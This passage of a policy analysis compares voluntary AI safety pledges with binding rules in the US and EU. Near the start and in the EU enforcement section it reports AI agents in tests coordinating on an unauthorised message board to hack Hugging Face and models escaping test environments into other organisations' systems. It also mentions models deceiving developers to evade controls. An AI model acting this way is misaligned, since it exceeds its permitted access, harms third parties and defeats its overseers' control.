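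Wang and colleagues mainly criticize the pledge's design, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments and did not define what would satisfy them. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing any such pledge, explaining what they changed because of it. If the 2023 signatories had done this, it would be much easier to distinguish what they began doing after the pledge from what they were already doing.

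### The accord of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Common Dreams (2026) also lists Google.

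These incidents made it harder for companies to argue that their own controls were enough. They also affected the wording of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not this time, although a Microsoft representative and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting.

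The two-page accord sets out four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and makes sure they do not hack other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently checks the same thing. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

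The audit and the board committee go beyond the 2023 pledge, which asked for outside testing of models but not for outside checks on a company's controls. In other respects the accord is weaker. It originally had no deadlines, named no auditors and set no penalties. The four layers do not require a company to publish what its auditor finds, whereas the 2023 signatories promised public reports. They also do not require a company to stop training or withhold a model, which clause IV of the Seoul commitments does require in extreme cases.

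The signatories wrote that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the measures whether or not a law required them to. They accepted that a law might make sense but did not ask for one, whereas in 2023 the White House had written that managing the risks "will require" new laws.

### How people read the accord

Critics in Congress saw the accord as a substitute for law. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote, "Self-regulation? That's a recipe for disaster", and Representative Yvette Clarke expected "more promises made and broken in secret". The politicians behind the accord gave them reason to think so. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Common Dreams reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, had called for voluntary commitments while other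 members introduced bills with mandatory safeguards. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, also described the White House as trying to avoid heavy regulation.

Johnson's position is some of the better American evidence that pledges crowd out binding rules, because he can influence which bills reach a vote and he preferred a pledge. But he gave other reasons for his position. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he said that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Trump had opposed new regulation long before September, and his administration had already tried to displace state laws. Both men could cite the accord, but they would probably have resisted a bill even without it.

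The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord a "valuable building block" for regulation. It argues mainly that companies can choose their own auditors and adapt their controls as models change, while an outsider still looks for faults before anyone is hurt. This avoids a government licensing scheme, and Cato warns that rules imposed in advance can be overly prescriptive and harm innovation. The argument for flexible controls is reasonable, but the argument for letting companies choose their auditors is weaker. A company that pays its auditor and can replace it has some influence over the result, and the accord includes no test of the auditor's independence.

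Cato also noted that a new developer could decline to sign, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that might later govern them. Both are serious problems if the pledge is meant as a building block for later rules. If the main danger is a careless newcomer, an agreement among six established companies does little to reduce it.

The accord also omits measures that two signatories had wanted a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to coordinate on slowing frontier development, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. These omissions are some evidence against the idea that the two companies designed the accord to avoid binding rules. Because the accord needed the signatures of Trump and six competitors, it was likely to contain only what the least willing of them would accept. Mark Zuckerberg, who had implied that an industry-wide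 slowdown was unnecessary, called the accord "a start".

### Punishing a broken promise as deception

A company that publicly makes a voluntary pledge and then breaks it can face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. Cato argues that this gives the accord "enough teeth to punish bad actors".

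The FTC has used the same power against companies that broke their privacy promises. Facebook settled such charges in 2011 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The case supports Cato's argument, but it also shows that the method can be slow, because a first offence usually leads to an order and heavy penalties come only if the company breaks it.

The strength of an FTC case against a signatory of the accord would depend on which promise the company broke. If it announced that it had hired an external auditor when it had not, the FTC would have a fairly strong case, because the announcement would be a false statement of fact. If the auditor existed but the company's controls were poor, the company could argue that it had kept its promise, since the accord calls for "robust" controls without defining the word. The FTC would also have to show that the promise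 mattered to customers. The accord's stated aim of building trust with "customers and the public" might help the FTC show this.

Enforcement of this kind punishes companies for breaking specific promises. As a side effect, lawyers will advise companies to make vague ones. It also does not apply to developers that promise nothing.

The FTC's 2026 investigation does not yet show whether the agency would bring such a case. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the signing, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have started as a check on the accord. It might cover older promises, including those of 2023.

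The administration may not see the FTC as the accord's enforcer. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with the companies. According to HeadTopics' *Six AI Giants Self-Regulate in White House Agreement Under Trump*, one of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson of the FTC. He may therefore have to decide whether to sue companies he is also supposed to work with.

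Cato has the opposite worry, that officials could use uncertainty about the accord to punish companies they dislike. The accord does not specify who decides whether controls are robust, or whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action. Cato cited the export controls that the administration had placed on Anthropic's models. A statute would limit the government's discretion as well as the companies', so even an opponent of heavy regulation has a reason to prefer one.

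Pledges could also harden into legal standards through private lawsuits. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If every major developer hires an external auditor, a court may come to regard a developer without one as careless. This would not require a vote in Congress, though Cato expects it to take time. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies instead on a computer fraud law, so the plaintiffs do not need a pledge.

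### What followed each pledge

Binding rules did follow the 2023 pledge, although they did not last. About fourteen weeks after the first companies signed, Biden issued an executive order whose reporting requirement made part of the commitments on testing and information sharing a legal duty. But the administration was preparing the order while it was still collecting signatures, so the pledge and the order were probably two parts of one plan. The sequence shows that a pledge need not stop a government that intends to regulate, but it is weaker evidence that the pledge helped bring about the rules.

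The duty lasted less than fifteen months, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had passed nothing to replace it. No federal regulation on substantially the same issues is in force, so under the terms they accepted, the 2023 signatories are still supposed to keep their commitments.

The 2026 accord gained some deadlines in its third month, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December. SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, attended in xAI's place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting their controls in place. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet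 by then to review compliance.

These dates correct one of the accord's main weaknesses. In January, outsiders should be able to see whether six auditors have been hired, and the FTC can pursue a company that falsely claims to have one. But the companies still write the standards that the auditors will apply, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a date.

There has been less progress in writing the accord into law. On the day he signed it, Trump ordered his science adviser to draft legislation within 60 days, but only to give "super intelligence" a legal definition. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). By comparison, the Biden administration announced that it was drafting an executive order less than two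 months after the first companies signed the 2023 pledge.

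## The EU AI Act: lobbying by signatories, and pledges turned into duties

The EU's AI Act binds most of the companies that signed the White House and Seoul pledges. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied to narrow it while lawmakers were drafting it, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace part of it with codes of conduct. The Act still became law in 2024, with duties for frontier developers that resemble the companies' voluntary pledges.

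### What the Act bans and requires

The Act applies in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned practices including social scoring, manipulative techniques, untargeted scraping of facial images and, with some exceptions, emotion recognition at work and in education. A company that breaks a ban can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These bans are close to red lines, but none covers loss of control or help with building weapons, the dangers that most worried governments at Bletchley.

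Other rules cover "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and AI used as a safety component in a medical device or a lift.

General-purpose models have their own rules, which have applied since August 2025. A developer must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though that threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

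The developer of a systemic-risk model has four further duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

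The 2023 White House signatories had made similar promises to red-team models, share information with governments and guard model weights. Article 55 does not require developers to keep one Seoul pledge, which was to define an intolerable level of risk and halt if they reached it.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

AlgoSoc provided no documents to support its claim that OpenAI lobbied privately against regulation, but five months earlier TIME had published some. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports on a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests. The table compares OpenAI's requests in the white paper with the outcomes Perrigo reported.

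| OpenAI's request | Outcome by June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default | Parliament left out the wording and gave foundation models a separate category with fewer requirements |
| Delete an amendment making systems high-risk if their output could falsely pass as human-made | Parliament left out the amendment |
| Exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Lawmakers added an exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions |
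| Let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a lengthy new assessment | None reported |

The June 2023 version, which Perrigo called the final text, was only the European Parliament's position for negotiations with member governments. The adopted law still took the same approach on the main point, setting separate duties for general-purpose models instead of classing them all as high-risk.

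Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". She is right about the result, but that doesn't show that the white paper caused it. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, not on those that build general models. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

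Some of the requests were also reasonable. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw should be able to fix it without waiting for an official assessment. Rules written for particular uses are also hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses.

In the white paper, OpenAI described its own safety measures at length, called its approach to mitigating risks "industry-leading," and worried that the law might still capture all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read this as a request to be trusted to self-regulate. He complained that companies boast about their safety work but refuse when someone proposes to make it the legal minimum. OpenAI had not yet signed a pledge with any government, so the white paper shows that a company used self-regulation to argue against a binding rule, but not that it used a signed pledge to do so.

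OpenAI's public position was different by May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems. That month, he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the warning. Supporting licences for the most powerful future systems is consistent with objecting to treating GPT-3 as high-risk. But according to a Commission source who spoke to TIME anonymously, OpenAI's staff had not told officials in June 2022 what good regulation should look like.

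OpenAI avoided less regulation through the separate category for general-purpose models than seemed likely in 2023. Its duties as a developer of these models have applied since August 2025, while most duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

France, Germany and Italy endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in early November 2023. Less than three weeks later, the press obtained a joint paper in which the three governments opposed statutory rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). They argued, in remarks quoted in Verdict, that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology.

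Under the proposal, developers would publish a data sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. It is hard to see what "mandatory" would have meant in practice during that period.

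The three governments also wanted the codes to follow the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, a nonbinding text that the G7 had agreed only weeks before. This is the best European evidence for crowding out, because the governments offered soft-law principles in place of statutory duties already under negotiation. It fits what Shaffer and Pollack describe more closely than most of the AI record does, since there was a specific rule to displace.

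This still doesn't prove that the Hiroshima text made the difference. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models and did not want strict rules for them, and their governments had an interest in protecting them. The three governments could have written a code of conduct from scratch. The attempt also failed on its central point, because about three weeks later negotiators agreed on an Act with binding duties for general-purpose models, backed by fines. The final text kept codes, but as a way of showing compliance with the law.

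### How a voluntary code can show compliance

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others, on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of systemic-risk models. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

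A developer that trains a model above the systemic-risk threshold must meet Article 55 whether or not it signs the voluntary code. If it signs, it can follow the safety chapter and use its records to demonstrate compliance to the Commission. If it doesn't sign, it must find another adequate way to demonstrate compliance, which the Commission will assess. The European Commission's *Article 53* contains the same arrangement for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

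The code does not protect a signatory from enforcement. A developer gets a legal presumption of compliance only by following a harmonised European standard, a technical standard that the Commission has requested for this purpose. Developers may rely on the code only until such a standard exists.

The code's safety chapter closely resembles the Seoul commitments. A developer writes a safety framework, defines in advance which risks it will accept, and proceeds with a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer still sets the levels of acceptable risk, but it now has to justify them to a regulator. The public may learn less, because developers must send the full framework to the AI Office but publish a summary only where that helps to reduce systemic risk. If one of Mistral's models crosses the threshold, the company will have to give the Commission the framework that it promised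 at Seoul and had not published by June 2026.

Meta signed the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second objection has some basis, since Article 55 contains no explicit rule about when to proceed with a model. But Meta had already accepted such a rule at Seoul. If it objected only to other parts of the code, such as the copyright chapter, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Meta's refusal to accept a limit similar to its earlier pledge once a regulator could check it is one of the strongest examples for critics who accuse signatories of safety-washing, although refusing did not exempt Meta from the Act.

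The code is also becoming a standard for companies that did not sign it. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before EU authorities, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Under Article 55, however, a company that has not signed only has to comply with the Act itself in another way.

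In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also described the Act as requiring more than its text does. She told Portuguese journalists that it obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires testing but does not mention outside experts, while the voluntary code does. If the Commission enforces the Act this way, part of the code will have become a duty without another vote in Parliament. A company could challenge the enforcement in court.

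### The omnibus of 2026

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its main effect on the AI Act was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported in *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* that the Commission wanted to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive.

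The official grounds for the proposal were economic and practical. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces it to a Commission plan of February 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens on business. It also quotes Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which warned that excessive regulation could put EU companies at a disadvantage. The amending regulation's preamble, in the version published by the Council of the EU, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise those companies.

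The practical argument for delay is fairly strong. A company that must prove its hiring software is safe needs to know what counts as proof, and so does the authority that checks it. But the argument justifies a delay only until the standards are ready, and a company that dislikes the duties has little reason to help finish the standards quickly.

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with the published positions of technology companies and their trade associations. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics. The report concludes that the companies shaped the proposals, with help from the Trump administration and the European far right. Such a comparison can show that companies got much of what they wanted, but not how much they would have got without lobbying,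 because the Commission had its own reasons for wanting simpler rules.

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to its own decision that standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament rejected this and set fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It also extended the list of banned practices from eight to ten by adding AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

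The omnibus is weak evidence that safety pledges displace binding rules. Neither official reason for delaying the high-risk rules involves a voluntary pledge, and the duties for general-purpose models, which most resemble the Seoul commitments, kept their original date. Lobbying probably contributed to the delay, but companies could have lobbied just as hard without signing a pledge.

### Enforcement since August 2026

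On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its market access and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Some requests concerned safety, external evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies can face fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

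On 11 September, after the disclosures about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

It is less clear that the Act covers the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried it out were taking part in an internal test, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply to such incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

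The experts' reading is persuasive for a model that never goes on sale, but weaker for one the developer later releases, because Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from development. If the experts are right, the law is narrower here than the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, which both cover training.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Both companies had told the Commission about the first incidents before they became public, an official said in a report carried by Euronext. But Virkkunen said the Commission still had no complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes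 did not know what their own agents were doing, a problem that a duty to report incidents can't fix.

As of early November the Commission had only asked questions, though Virkkunen said it could open investigations. An open letter from CeSIA, The Future Society and the Swiss group Pour Demain urged EU leaders to go further by evaluating models and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. The groups' main complaint, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

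Virkkunen has also said that companies' warnings of catastrophic danger could be part of their marketing, and that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If many regulators share this view, talking about safety brings a company less legitimacy in Brussels than critics assume.

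### Did the pledges become law?

The content of the pledges ended up in binding rules, but the timing suggests that the pledges were at most part of the reason. Parliament had backed duties on foundation models before the first White House signatures, and negotiators settled the outline of the Act five months before Seoul, so the Seoul commitments cannot be the origin of Article 55. The White House pledge could have influenced the article's wording, but both texts may reflect what safety researchers were recommending at the time.

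The Code of Practice is a better candidate for a case of pledges turning into duties. When its drafters started work, leading developers already had safety frameworks, and the Seoul commitments had set out a common outline for them. The drafters could ask for something that companies had publicly called feasible, which must have made it harder for those companies to object. Without the frameworks, the drafters would have had to invent a way to manage risks that few people had experience managing.

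The drawback of starting from the companies' own practice is that the code still lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, which is what critics of the Seoul text disliked most. A regulator working from nothing might have set common limits. It might also have produced something vaguer, or nothing by the deadline, so it isn't clear that the code was the worse outcome. Whoever drafts the harmonised standard meant to replace the code will have to decide whether to leave the limits on acceptable risk to developers or fix them for the whole industry.

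## State laws in the United States: from SB 1047 to required safety frameworks

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so the first American ones came from the states. California's SB 1047 never became law, but it produced the best evidence in writing of how companies that had signed pledges responded to a binding version of them. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic sent letters about the bill, and OpenAI cited the pledges in arguing against it.

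### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. The operations threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it was also about ten times the computing used to train any existing model.

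Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had duties before it even began training. It had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to:

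- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours
- let employees report dangers to the state without punishment.

The bill's central rule prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is similar to the promise to halt in clause IV of the Seoul commitments, but narrower because it would not have stopped a company from training such a model. The bill let a court decide which risks were unreasonable, a judgement that clause IV leaves to the company.

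The attorney general could have sued a developer for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The penalties would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company would therefore have taken a legal risk by letting its safety standards fall below its competitors', though not if they all lowered their standards together.

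### What the companies objected to

In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) objected to California regulating frontier models, arguing that they affect national security and that the federal government has the expertise to regulate them. It thought states could still make rules on narrower issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the bill's enforcement provisions only to object that state bodies would carry them out.

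In its letter, OpenAI asked for federal regulation. Wanting one national rule is reasonable, and few state agencies know much about biological weapons. But the three federal bills OpenAI endorsed in the letter would not have put a duty on any frontier developer. By the company's own description, they would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and improved AI education.

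In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that SB 1047 created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests it required. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he also said that the bill placed unrealistic obligations on developers of open models. Meta lets anyone download its models, so it can't shut down every copy or control how people modify them. A committee amendment later limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but the bill still required developers to take reasonable care over some modified versions.

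Sherman was right that the tests were immature. But a month earlier, at the Seoul summit, Meta had promised to assess its models for severe risks and set thresholds for them. The two positions are consistent if Meta thought the science was good enough to support a promise but not to justify legal penalties. That distinction is fair, but it also means Meta did not expect anyone to hold it to a strict reading of the promise.

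Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). But a legislative analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* recorded Google's formal position as opposed unless the bill changed, so Google had not rejected every possible state law.

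In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It wanted the law to require a published safety protocol but leave the contents to the company. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly punish companies for failing to publish or implement a protocol or for lying about it. If a catastrophe did happen and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability. Anthropic got some of what it wanted:

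| Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Division gone, some powers moved to another agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek a court order |
| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging reasonable care | Included |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Duty remained |
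| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors still included |

On the same day as OpenAI's letter of opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. It thought the remaining burdens were manageable if the state used its powers carefully. So the changes more or less satisfied one signatory, but no amendment by California could have met OpenAI's objection.

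The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) also rejected amending the bill. In its request for a veto, CalChamber (2024) agreed that AI safety needed regulation but argued that there was "no fixing this bill". After the veto, CalChamber offered in *Artificial Intelligence* to support "reasonable safety frameworks" provided they did not regulate the models themselves. Its main objection was therefore to any law that regulated models. Some of its earlier complaints had been narrower, and legislators had acted on them. For example, it had complained that developers had to certify a model as safe before training it, when they couldn't yet test it. The Assembly committee removed that provision, but CalChamber continued to oppose the bill.

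### Pledges on both sides of the argument

OpenAI's letter listed the Bletchley Declaration, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul Declaration and the White House voluntary commitments as federal and international work already under way. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to support a national approach, which it said was why many CalChamber members had signed the White House commitments. These are among the clearest examples of signatories, or a group that represents them, using voluntary pledges to argue against a specific binding rule.

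Both documents also relied on Biden's executive order, which bound developers. OpenAI wrote that it had signed on to the order and that the order included the voluntary commitments, although the commitments came first. Wiener had pointed to the Republican promise to repeal the order. Trump repealed it five months after OpenAI's letter, whereas a state law would not have depended on who won the presidential election.

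Supporters of the bill cited the pledges too. Wiener said that the heads of Meta, Google and OpenAI "have volunteered to testing and that's what this bill asks them to do", in remarks published by NZ Herald. But the bill would also have imposed liability, required audits and banned unreasonably risky releases, none of which were in the White House pledge. He argued more persuasively in legislative hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. Less than two years later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, under the same chief executive.

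### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He worried that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

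Newsom's objection that the bill covered only the largest models has some merit, but it is a reason to pass a broader law. Wiener had set a high threshold to spare startups and academics, and a bill that also covered smaller models would have drawn more opposition from business.

Newsom did not give the companies' pledges as a reason for the veto. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He did mention that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing guidance on national security risks, which is a different kind of nonbinding work. The pledges were part of the case against SB 1047, but they did not stop the legislature from passing it, and nothing in Newsom's message suggests that they led to the veto.

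### SB 53: the frameworks become compulsory

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy on frontier models. Wiener drew on the group's work for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

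Three of its duties correspond closely to promises that companies made at Seoul:

| Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (clause II) | Publish a framework that describes how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Be publicly transparent about safety practices (clause VII) | Follow the published framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release |
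| Explain how outsiders take part in assessments, "if at all" (clause VIII) | Describe any use of outside assessors, with no duty to use them |

The largest addition is enforcement by the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested for SB 1047.

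SB 53 makes illegal some conduct that the Seoul commitments allowed. It sets a deadline for the report on a new model, so any company the law covers would violate it by delaying a report as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases and has no equivalent of clause IV. A company must describe how it considers risk when it decides whether to release a model, but it can write a framework that permits the release. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic abandoned its unilateral pledge to pause, and did not prevent the change.

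SB 53 also has no outside audits, no shutdown requirement and no special liability for catastrophes, and it defines reportable incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury, though a model that deceives its developer to evade controls can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore have been easier to leave unreported under SB 53 than under SB 1047.

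Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic said it still preferred federal rules but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The law resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, which covered publishing a protocol and being honest about it. It lacks the third part, liability, which Anthropic had called the core of the proposal. In August 2024, Anthropic had warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

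OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, a company could have satisfied a state law by joining a voluntary arrangement. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

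New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it originally prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed it and called for a federal law.

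Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits, one of the elements California had dropped. The main weakness in SB 53's enforcement is that the state has little way of knowing whether a company followed its framework unless an employee reports a breach. Audits address that weakness, but a company that writes its own framework can pass an audit even if the framework is poor.

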